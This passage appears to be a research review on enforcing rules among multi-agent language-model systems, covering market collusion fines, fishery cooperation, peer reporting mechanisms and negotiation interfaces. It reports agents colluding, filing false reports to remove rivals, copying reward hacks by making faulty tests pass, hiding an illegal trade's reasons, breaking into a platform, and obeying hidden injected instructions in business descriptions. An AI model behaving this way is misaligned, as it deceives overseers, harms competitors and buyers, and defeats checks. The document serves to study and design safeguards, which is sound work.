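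$$pS \ge \Delta\pi, \qquad \Delta\pi = \pi_C - \pi_N.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, $S$ is what the penalty costs the firm, and $\pi_C$ and $\pi_N$ are its profits per round from colluding and competing.

Each firm earns an extra 356 a round when the firms fully divide the market. The lowest fine is 35% of 1,800, or 630, so the programs would have to fine a firm in at least 56% of the rounds in which it colludes to cancel that gain. The highest fine is 1,800, so fining it in 20% of those rounds would be enough.

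The calculation treats each round separately, but the programs need several rounds of evidence and begin with a warning. A firm that colludes for five rounds before its first fine has already gained 1,778, nearly three times the lowest fine of 630. A single fine of that size wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain, so deterrence depends heavily on how quickly the fines repeat and rise.

### Results

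The table shows the mean collusion tier for each pairing.

| Firms | No rules | Written rule | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| **All runs** | **3.10** | **3.02** | **1.82** |
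| **Severe collusion** | **50%** | **44.4%** | **5.6%** |

The written rule made little difference on average. Severe collusion occurred in 40 runs with the rule and 45 without it, a gap that chance could easily produce. The average combines changes in opposite directions, since Grok colluded less under the rule and GPT-5 Mini colluded more. GPT-5 Mini's increase is weak evidence that the rule backfired, because with only 15 runs in each condition, an increase that large would occur about one time in ten if the rule had no effect.

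The enforced rules lowered the tier in all six pairings and left only 5 runs with severe collusion. The programs acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. They rejected another 244 suspensions because the coordination hadn't lasted long enough. In theory, a large enough fine deters violations and never has to be charged, but these agents seem to have learned about the fines largely by paying them.

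### Was it the fines or the notices?

The enforced rules differed from the written one in feedback as well as fines. Under the enforced rules, each firm received its status, its rival's status and advice to diversify its production every round. A firm might have followed that advice even without a threat to its profits. The imposed rules in the mobile-network experiment had a similar problem because they combined a filter with a blacklist.

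While choosing their design, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied how prominent the fines were, how long fine levels lasted, and the timing and number of credits. They don't report the results, and none of the variations they list removes the fines while keeping the notices. The average run had 3.4 warnings and 4.7 fines, so warnings often failed to end the violations. The fines therefore probably mattered, but these counts don't show how much.

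Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a warning and a penalty separately. Two sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. Garra scored the final prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a monopolist would charge. The average score was 0.57 without a regulator and 0.24 when the prompt warned that a regulator was watching and might impose penalties, although none existed.

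In another version, the prompt didn't mention a regulator, but the simulation deducted a penalty that grew with how far and how long prices stayed above the competitive level. The sellers saw only their reduced profits, and their notes showed no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. The average fell to 0.08. By the end, the penalty took less than 5% of their profits on average.

So a penalty can work without an explanation, and a warning can have some effect without a penalty. Which works better is less certain, because Garra ran each version only seven times. Prices ended above the competitive level in six of the seven runs with the warning and three of the seven with the penalty, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in four. Garra didn't test the two together, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did.

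The wording of the goal in Garra's prompt mattered more than the warning. When the prompt encouraged sellers to experiment and reminded them that lower prices attract customers, the average without a regulator fell by 0.74 to −0.17, slightly below the competitive level. The warning lowered the average by 0.33.

### Did buyers benefit?

Specialisation and concentration helped determine both the fines and the collusion tier. Firms could therefore improve their tier by doing what the notices asked, whether or not prices fell. The comparison of the three sets of rules covers market structure and profits, not prices. The formulas for the market show how far prices and tiers can diverge:

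| Outcome | Units of cheaper product | Units of other product | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 47 | 27 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| Full division | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 | 4 |
| Specialised overproduction | 80 | 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4 |
| Equal restriction | 30 | 30 | 70 | 1,500 | 0 |

The third row is close to what Lin and colleagues often saw in the original experiment. It counts as severe collusion, yet buyers pay less than in the Nash equilibrium and the firms gain nothing. In the last row, both firms hold back production equally and buyers pay the full monopoly price, but the tier is 0. The monitoring program might still have caught this, since it also checked for outputs that stayed too similar. No run ended in tier 0, so no pair did exactly this, but a lower tier doesn't guarantee lower prices.

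Total profits fell from 79,829 per run without rules to 66,815 under enforcement, but the fall may partly reflect the fines. The experiment gives strong evidence that enforcement stopped firms from specialising, and weaker evidence that it protected buyers.

### More than two sellers

Firms can coordinate more easily in small groups. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 agents set prices with no rule against collusion. Prices ended 22% above the competitive level with two sellers and 36% with three, but only 11% with four and 3% with five. The agents also colluded less when one pursued only immediate profit or had no access to its rival's past prices.

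In a market with many different sellers, there may be little collusion for a rule to prevent. Enforcement might also be harder, because a program would have to work out which sellers were coordinating. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose next testing larger markets and firms that can talk to each other.

### One sentence about fish

Guidance without penalties did much better in a shared fishery. In GovSim, the simulation used in several of the experiments on self-government, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, and the lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. Together the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 each.

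*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested fifteen models in the fishery and in two similar settings, a pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full twelve months in 8 of 15 runs, and most models never did. Several used it up in the first month, so each agent got 20 tons instead of the 120 it could have had over the year.

They then added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating the sustainable limit and that the resource would shrink if everyone took more. The resource lasted four months longer on average, and efficiency, measured against the largest sustainable harvest, rose by 24%.

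The sentence supplied a calculation that most models had failed to make, and it contained no prohibition or penalty. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch on their own, no model chose a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time.

Restraint can also be in an agent's own interest here. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month, and everyone then goes back to taking 10. The stock falls to 80 tons, then 60, then 20, and is gone in the fourth month. The agent that took more ends up with 44 tons instead of 120. An agent gains by taking more only if the others make up for it by catching less.

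Guidance does little to reduce that temptation. In another test, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months and then added a newcomer that cared only about its own profit. The group lasted the full year in 5 of 15 runs, down from 8, and the catches became much less equal. In some runs, the others talked the newcomer into taking less. The original agents had neutral instructions, so their success doesn't show that guidance would restrain a group of only self-interested agents.

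### Later versions of the fishery

Researchers have since added leaders, punishments and laws to this kind of simulation. The elected leaders studied by Faulkner and colleagues had no power to punish, yet groups that elected them lasted 128.6% longer than groups without a leader. But besides publishing a plan, the leaders alone saw an accurate record of every agent's catch after each harvest, and they opened the discussion with a report on it. If the leader reported honestly, an agent that took too much could expect the group to hear about it.

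In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, 2025), agents could copy successful neighbours and punish those that broke the group's norms. Models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation. Because the design included punishment, the experiment can't show how the norms would have affected cooperation without it.

Binding laws haven't clearly done better than discussion. When fish were plentiful, Rehm's communities survived more often with laws, but after a correction for testing several outcomes, the probability of a gain at least that large arising by chance was 21%. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, one of 40 communities with laws avoided starvation, compared with none of the 40 without. Enforcement may add little when agents already benefit from restraint, and it can't make up for a shortage of fish.

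### A prohibition that worked

The difference between fisheries and markets doesn't fully explain the contrast. Keppo and colleagues also had pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents set prices, and patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive level. When the prompt told them to avoid tacit collusion, without saying how, they charged 29% less than that level. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that the same model colluded more under their written rule.

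The agents set prices lower than competition required. Each unit cost 1.00 to make, and they charged 1.04, earning 0.04 per sale. At the competitive price of about 1.47, they would have earned about 0.47. They faced no penalty for charging more, so agents that cared only about profit would have ignored the instruction. The instruction must therefore have changed what the agents were trying to do.

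An agent also gets its goal from the prompt, so a written prohibition can become part of that goal, unlike an outside mediator's advice to the agents in game theory. Keppo and colleagues ran each version only five times, but a change from 57% above to 29% below is too large to attribute to chance.

### Why do some written rules work?

One difference is how clearly the rule tells an agent what to do. The sentence in the fishery gave a specific limit, and an agent that sets prices can avoid collusion by charging less. In the two-product market, it's harder to know when specialisation becomes collusion, because a firm that competes honestly still makes nearly twice as much of its cheaper product as of the other. The written notice also told the firm to maximise its own profit.

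Rehm found a similar effect in votes on removing an agent from the group. Telling voters that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning lowered support by 28 percentage points. The proposal clearly met none of these conditions. Telling voters that the removed agent would die lowered support by only 10 points.

Whether a written rule restrains agents also depends on who is hurt when they break it. Overfishing hurts the other agents, who can see it and complain. When two firms divide a market, both can gain, so neither has a reason to hold the other to the rule, and the buyers have no agent in the game to object.

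A written rule restrains an agent least when the agent can't meet its target without breaking the rule. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) gave agents a labour-cost target that eventually fell to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Five of the eight models paid the illegal wage, and the other three obeyed the minimum. In a matched version where the target never fell below the minimum, the models always complied.

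Agents that buy supplies for a company face a milder form of this conflict. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes such agents as weighing the use of a certified supplier against saving money. They openly justified their violations. In an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, GPT-4 acted as a trader under pressure from its manager, made an illegal insider trade and then hid its reasons. Strong prohibitions in the prompt made the deception less common but didn't eliminate it.

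These differences don't fully explain why GPT-5 Mini obeyed one prohibition and not the other. The experiments used different games, wordings and measures of collusion, and nobody has tested the same text in both games. A platform would also have a problem getting firms to use either prohibition. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to put such an instruction in their agents' prompts, and that a regulator may be unable to check whether they have.

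## Can agents turn enforcement to their own advantage?

A platform that can't see an agent's prompt can still judge what the agent does. Watching every agent all the time takes a lot of resources, so the platform may ask agents to report one another. When Ye and Steinhardt tested this with language-model agents in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), some agents used their reports to get rid of competitors.

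### Three contests with a way to report rivals

The agents spent 15 rounds in one of three simulated settings, each with written rules adapted from a real policy. In the marketing setting, every agent wrote a post advertising its product. Sixty-four simulated users could each vote for one post, and an agent's reward was its number of votes. The rules followed Meta's advertising standards, which ban deceptive claims, among other things.

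In the chatbot setting, randomly paired agents answered the same user request. Five simulated users voted on the answers, and the winner got 1 point. The rules came from OpenAI's usage policies. The third setting was a larger version of the GovSim fishery, with 3,000 fish and a limit of 100 per agent per round. Its rules required sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

Any agent could also report another and give a reason. Under the simplest mechanism, one report removed the accused agent without anyone checking whether it was true, and the removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the game.

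Half of the agents were meant to comply with the rules and half were not. In the main version, all of them ran on the same Qwen model, but the non-compliant half had extra training on bad advice and insecure code, while the compliant half had extra training on good advice and secure code. The training material was unrelated to the three settings, and every agent had instructions to follow the rules. In other versions, Ye and Steinhardt used prompts to make agents non-compliant. In the mildest prompt, they told agents to win at all costs and did not mention reports. In a second they hinted at misusing reports, and in a third they explicitly told agents to misuse them.

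### False reports

The non-compliant agents, which were trained on bad data, broke the rules much more often than the compliant ones. In the marketing and chatbot settings, they also filed far more false reports, although their training had never covered reporting. One marketing agent wrote that it would report a rival because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Only non-compliant agents stated such a motive openly. In both settings, the mechanism removed compliant agents almost as fast as non-compliant ones. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B.

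In the marketing setting, an agent can gain votes by falsely reporting another. Sixteen agents share at most 64 votes, an average of 4 each. Removing one agent raises the average for the rest to 4.27, whether or not the removed agent broke a rule. An agent gives up nothing by reporting, so even this small gain is reason enough to file a false report.

The benefit of removing a rival is less clear in the chatbot setting. The remaining agents still meet in pairs, so removing a rival of average strength doesn't help an agent win more matches, though it may move the agent up the leaderboard. The agents may therefore have been reacting to the idea of a competitor without working out what they would gain from a report. The rate of false reports also stayed about the same as groups grew from 16 to 64 agents, even though removing one marketing rival raises the others' average by 6.7% in a group of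 16 and only 1.6% in a group of 64.

In the fishery, the agents trained on bad data mostly reported agents that had broken the rules. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. An agent that overfishes leaves less for everyone, so removing it helps the others most, whereas in a contest for votes, removing any rival helps. That is plausible, but violators were also easier to identify in the fishery, where agents saw every other agent's last catch. A marketing agent saw only the most popular posts, and a chatbot saw only its last opponent's answer. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

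Agents with the "win at all costs" prompt were less restrained. They filed so many false reports in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds.

A few agents trained on bad data also used private messages to threaten competitors or to recruit others to report a third agent. Orange's blacklist of operators wasn't open to this abuse, because the service recorded each refusal itself and didn't depend on accusations.

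### Checking the reports

One improvement is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small language model as the checker, since a large one would cost too much on a busy platform. The checker read the rules, the accuser's reason and the accused agent's last three rounds of actions, and the mechanism removed the agent only if the checker found a clear violation.

The platform must now check every report, and an agent whose report is rejected can file another. A harsher version, called Backfire, removes the accuser whenever the checker rejects its report. This deters false reports, but it also removes an honest agent after a single mistake by either the agent or the checker.

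### A reliability score that falls faster each time

The better mechanisms keep a score for each agent's reliability as a reporter. If the checker has upheld $v$ of an agent's reports and rejected $f$, the score is

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+f}.$$

Each new agent starts with a score of 2/3, which sets how much weight its reports carry. When agents report someone, the mechanism adds up the accusers' scores and calls the checker only if the total reaches 2/3, so a new agent can trigger a check alone. After one rejected report, its score falls to 1/2, and its next accusation needs support from another agent or must be repeated in a later round. A false report only reduces the weight of the agent's later reports, and the mechanism never removes an agent for making one.

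An agent can exploit this formula by mixing false reports with true ones. If 30% of its reports are false, its score settles at 0.7, which is higher than a newcomer's. Ye and Steinhardt first considered counting each false report $k$ times, with $k = 3$. If an agent lies half the time, its score then settles at 0.25 instead of 0.5. But an agent that lies less than one time in seven still keeps a score above a newcomer's indefinitely.

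The final version makes each false report more expensive than the one before. The first counts 3 times, the second 6 times and the third 9 times, so that

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+3\,(1+2+\dots+f)} = \frac{2+v}{3+v+\tfrac{3}{2}f(f+1)}.$$

The penalty now grows with the square of the number of false reports, while the total for true reports grows only linearly. If an agent keeps lying at any steady rate, its score therefore falls toward zero.

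| | Equal weight | Triple weight | Escalating weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after 1 false report | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Score after 3 false reports | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| True reports needed to make up for 3 false ones | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| False reports possible among 300 without ending below 2/3 | 100 | 42 | 9 |

### How much the improvements helped

Ye and Steinhardt compared how quickly each mechanism removed agents that had broken a rule with how quickly it removed agents that hadn't. Random removal would score 1, and a mechanism that removed violators at a steady 2 times the rate of compliant agents would score 2. The table covers the agents trained on bad data and those explicitly instructed to misuse reports.

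| Mechanism | Marketing, trained | Chatbots, trained | Fishery, trained | Marketing, instructed | Chatbots, instructed | Fishery, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Reliability score, equal weight | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
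| Reliability score, escalating | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

When the mechanisms removed the same share of violators, the best one wrongly removed half as many compliant agents as the simplest one. Backfire did best against agents explicitly told to lie, because they filed so many false reports that it could punish. It also had the worst result of all, 0.72, when it removed compliant chatbots faster than violators. Against agents given only the "win at all costs" prompt, plain checking did best in the marketing and chatbot settings.

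The escalating score came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and agent type, so it is the safest choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of agents it will face. But small differences in these scores mean little. The same mechanism scored 3.40 against the trained marketing agents in a side experiment with four runs, compared with 2.76 in the table, which used eight.

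The escalating penalty can hurt honest agents over time, but 15 rounds are too few to show this. Suppose the checker rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports. After 100 reports, the agent has 95 accepted reports and needs 90 to make up for its 5 failures. After 120, it has 114 and needs 126 to make up for 6 failures, so its score has dropped below a newcomer's. On a platform that runs for months, the most active honest reporters could lose their influence. Letting old failures expire would fix this, but it would also erase the failures of agents that lied.

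Ye and Steinhardt leave several other problems open. An agent could try to fool the checker directly, which their agents did not attempt. Their analysis of the formulas assumes that each agent lies at a constant rate, so it doesn't cover agents that watch their own score or work together. Permanent removal was the only penalty. Reporting was voluntary, so many violations may have gone unreported. The population was also fixed, whereas on an open platform the owner of a discredited agent might register a new one with a score of 2/3.

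### Agents that punishment doesn't reach

Even an accurate report may not change the behaviour of the agent it exposes. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) put ten agents running on a Grok model in a simulated town where they could rob or punch one another. One agent's profile told it to create conflict. When agents could report crimes from anywhere, that agent committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

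The researchers roughly estimated that an offender gained 80 points of influence from a typical crime and lost 210 if a report was proven. The victim or a witness would have had to report at least 38% of crimes to make them unprofitable, and agents reported about a third. Agents had a reason to stay silent, since offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. When the software refused to carry out criminal actions, there were no crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the protocol that blocked these actions, so they had an interest in this result, but they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

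False reports are more dangerous when the accuser also controls the judge. In another version, one organisation ran the platform, filed 55 false reports against other organisations' agents, and upheld them all. When the organisations each checked the records themselves, they upheld none of the reports.

### Cheating that spreads

A violation can also do damage after the platform has dealt with it, because other agents may copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

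Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Under the instructions, agents could not write code aimed at particular tests and had to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the test expected. An automatic check labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

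When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents given an empty team record without the sentence.

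Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats, though less often. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying less than one might expect. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised. In another, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat (34%) also cheated. That rate is far below 94% but far above the 7% for agents working alone.

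Vaid also placed a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' previous work without labels. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. The spread depended heavily on the task, since all 3,055 agents given a second problem followed the rule.

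The timing of a warning affected how many agents cheated. When an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat that had no label, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the cheat had already been marked as accepted. In the networks, warnings kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheating spreads between coding agents, and that a separate reviewer reduces it but sometimes rejects honest work.

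### Punishing one case at a time

A mediator that deals with each violation separately may catch every one while cheating still grows. Suppose six agents see each violation and 34% of them copy it, the same share as after the reviewer's rejection. Each violation then leads to about two more. Cheating declines only if fewer than one in six of the agents who see a violation copy it. This estimate is crude because the 34% doesn't come from a network where each agent has six neighbours, and some agents would have cheated anyway. But it suggests that a mediator must limit what other agents learn from a violation as well as punish the agent responsible.

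Publicity can also help enforcement. In the purchasing experiment in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier over a cheaper one 8% of the time when the stated risk of a fine was low. That rose to 92% after it learned that another company had been fined. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the effect was clear in only two of the twelve models.

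These results don't necessarily conflict with Vaid's. Purchasing agents who heard about a fine learned that they could be fined too, but they didn't learn a new way to cheat. In Vaid's study, the record showed agents a working method for passing a test that honest code could not pass. A mediator might therefore do best to announce the penalty and hide the method, but nobody has tested that combination. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops the spread, and advises platforms to mark work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

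The announced penalty also has to be large enough. With no fine mentioned, Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a firmly worded version of the purchasing rule. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was 2,400 dollars, the same amount saved by choosing the cheapest supplier, it obeyed 34% of the time. When an audit was likely and the fine was 7,200 dollars, it obeyed every time. The small fine seems to have worked as a price for breaking the rule. Five of the twelve models always obeyed even with the small fine, so a platform can't assume that all agents will respond alike.

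Peer reports may also become rare when cheating is common, so a mediator that relies on them would learn least about the groups that cheat most. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. One possible reason is that only agents already looking for ways to cheat could find the message board where the group coordinated.

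### Enforcing what can be measured

All these mechanisms enforce a measurable substitute for the behaviour people want. Vaid's automatic check measured whether code passed its tests, although the aim was correct code. The market-collusion detector measured how specialised two firms were, although buyers care about prices. When rewards and penalties depend on a measure, agents gain from any action that improves their score, including actions that defeat the measure's purpose.

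*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes this for models that train on the verdicts of an automatic checker. If the checker accepts a share $p$ of the answers and a share $q$ of those are wrong, the share of answers that are both accepted and correct is

$$p(1-q).$$

If training raises $p$ from 60% to 90% and $q$ from 50% to 80%, the checker's records show a large improvement even though correct answers have fallen from 30% to 18%. In the paper's simulations, acceptance rose and correctness fell throughout when half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, but both rose when only a tenth were wrong. The checker's records can't distinguish these cases because they include $p$ but not $q$.

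A more accurate checker reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* compared two checkers, one that agreed with a panel of stronger judges 92% of the time and one that agreed 76 to 82% of the time. Models trained with the better checker exploited its errors less, but they still earned credit that the panel would have refused. Anderson argues that even with another AI grader, training will push models to make bad behaviour subtler or hide it from the grader, as long as that behaviour brings high rewards.

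To estimate $q$, a mediator needs a second judgement that the agents' rewards don't depend on. In Ye and Steinhardt's experiment, the small checker ruled on reports during the game, and a larger model, GPT-5-mini, provided the second judgement afterwards by deciding which agents had really broken a rule. A still stronger model reread a sample of the transcripts and found that GPT-5-mini had missed between 20% and 24% of the violators. A platform could have a second judge review a random sample of actions, including unreported ones. A sample of 100 accepted actions would estimate $q$ to within about 10 percentage points, provided the second judge is right.

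## How does the negotiation interface change the result?

A mediator that carries messages shapes a negotiation before there is an agreement to enforce, because it sets the negotiation interface. The interface determines who may make an offer and in what order, whether offers are numbers or free text, who can read them, how long the talks last, and what else each side sees.

The negotiation interface matters only if all bargaining passes through the mediator. *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market that Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built at Microsoft, ensures this by routing every search, message, offer and payment through a central server. On real platforms, agents may bargain elsewhere. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated outside approved channels.

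A mediator that loses control of the conversation may still control what counts as a deal. In *TradeWar* (2026), where language-model agents negotiate over trade, software translates each signed proposal into fixed fields such as the parties, the product, the size of the concession and its duration. Terms that don't fit these fields have no effect on the simulated economy, even if the agents agreed to them in conversation.

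### Why contests say little about the interface

The largest bodies of data on automated negotiation come from contests. More than 850 people have taken part in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition since 2010, according to *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026). As *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes the usual format, the organisers fix a list of issues and give each party a private utility function of the form

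$$U(o) = \sum_k w_k\, v_k(o_k),$$

where $o_k$ is the outcome on issue $k$, $v_k$ is its value to the party and $w_k$ is the weight of that issue. In a newer contest, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), people wrote prompts for language-model agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. Warmth and planning helped the agents, much as they help people.

Contests compare different agents using the same interface, so they show who negotiates well under one set of conditions. In several of the experiments in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) instead ran the same nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba under different conditions. In their game, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, around 80 units, or low, around 40. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. If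 they don't agree within ten rounds, both get nothing.

### Who makes the first offer?

Going first hardly changed how the two sides divided the profit. Buyers got 54.1% of it when they went first and 52.8% when sellers did.

The order of offers had a clearer effect on what the first offer revealed. Buyers that went first asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so their offer usually revealed the level of demand, which the seller didn't know. Sellers that went first proposed 60.5 units, about midway between those two figures. If a mediator makes the informed agent go first, the offer will therefore often reveal that agent's private information, even if the agent never states it.

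In other experiments, opening offers pulled the price toward them. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), GPT and Gemini models haggling over a camera settled on higher prices when the seller opened at 550 dollars than at 520, and on lower prices when the buyer made the first offer. In a market experiment in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the side that moved first made widely varying opening offers, while the other side's opening offers clustered around the first offer it had seen.

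The difference may arise because Liang and Xu gave their agents the costs and profit formulas, which are a better guide to a fair price than the other side's opening offer. An agent that knows less about what price is fair has more reason to rely on that offer. A mediator could remove the advantage of going first by collecting both opening offers before showing either.

### When several sellers compete

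The order of offers matters far more when a buyer can accept one seller's offer before the others arrive. In *Magentic Marketplace*, customers' agents looked for a restaurant or contractor that met all of their requirements, and businesses' agents sent them proposals. The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never chose the third. Even GPT-4.1 in its best case chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

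The order of the search results had much less effect. When three identical businesses appeared in a list, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. The smaller Qwen3-4B chose the third one 57% of the time among restaurants and 67% among contractors.

The contrast suggests that the mediator could remove fast businesses' advantage by holding proposals briefly and delivering them together in random order. The stronger models would then probably compare the offers. The experiment didn't include such a delay. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may wait longer before accepting an offer.

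Bansal and colleagues found that customers did worse when the server showed their agents more businesses. They measured consumer welfare, the value of the orders that met customers' needs minus everything the customers paid. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose proposals may then arrive first. Choosing the first offer can then harm the customer if another offer is better.

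When the server instead supplied the three businesses that best matched each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. A good shortlist may help more than a wide choice, though it gives the mediator much influence over which businesses win customers.

The mediator also decides whether to pass on a business's own description unchanged. Some test businesses hid false system instructions in their descriptions that told customers' agents to choose the business or avoid its competitors. These instructions often redirected every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

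### Numbers, words and shorthand

Liang and Xu ran their 2,160 main negotiations again without free text. The agents could exchange only numerical offers and accept or reject them.

| | Numbers and text | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 3.15 |
| Share of the possible profit achieved | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Same, strongest models | 98.9% | 98.3% |
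| Same, weakest models | 91.0% | 87.7% |

Free text helped a little, though hardly at all among the strongest models. Its effect on how the agents split the profit depended on the model. When free text was removed, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5-mini on both sides, while the split shifted toward the seller for two of the Gemini models. The other models, apart from an older OpenAI one, showed no clear change. So a platform can't assume an interface is neutral just because both sides use it.

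Another advantage of fixed fields is that a mediator can check them. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side, against their instructions. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. In most of these cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weak models. If the mediator ran this check, both sides would have to trust the mediator with their costs and sales forecasts.

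A stricter format can also make it harder for agents to reach a deal. In *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (Lee, 2026), pairs of small models negotiated a purchase with five issues and 1,440 possible outcomes. They used ordinary English, a shorthand they had first agreed on themselves, or a shorthand that Lee supplied. In the main pairing, an OpenAI model and a Google model agreed on a shorthand in 121 of 135 dialogues but on a purchase in only 9. When an acceptable deal existed, talks ended in deadlock 51% of the time in English, 78% in the agents' own shorthand and 81% in the supplied one.

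In Madmon and Tennenholtz's message-format game, two companies solve their problem as soon as they choose the same format. Lee's agents agreed on a format but then failed at the bargain. Agents given a ready-made shorthand did no better, so the effort of agreeing on a format can't fully explain the failure. All the models ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made it harder for them to think in one form and write in another.

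Dialogues in the agents' own version of the shorthand cost 52% as much as those in English, mainly because the agents gave up sooner, after an average of 10.8 turns instead of 17.6. The savings were also uneven. In a pairing of Claude Haiku and a Qwen model, one side's costs fell by about 20% and the other's didn't fall at all.

### Deadlines and the cost of delay

Liang and Xu varied how much profit each side lost by delaying a deal. Each additional round multiplied a side's profit by its discount factor, $\delta$, and both sides knew both factors. A deal in the third round was worth 81% of its original value to a side with $\delta = 0.9$, but only 16% to a side with $\delta = 0.4$. Liang and Xu kept the ten-round limit fixed, so their results don't show what a shorter deadline would do.

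The agents reacted too little to this pressure. They took 3.39 rounds on average when both factors were 0.9, and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. In theory, they should have settled in 1.25 rounds on average. When Liang and Xu removed the penalty for delay, the agents took 4.02 rounds and reached about equally efficient deals.

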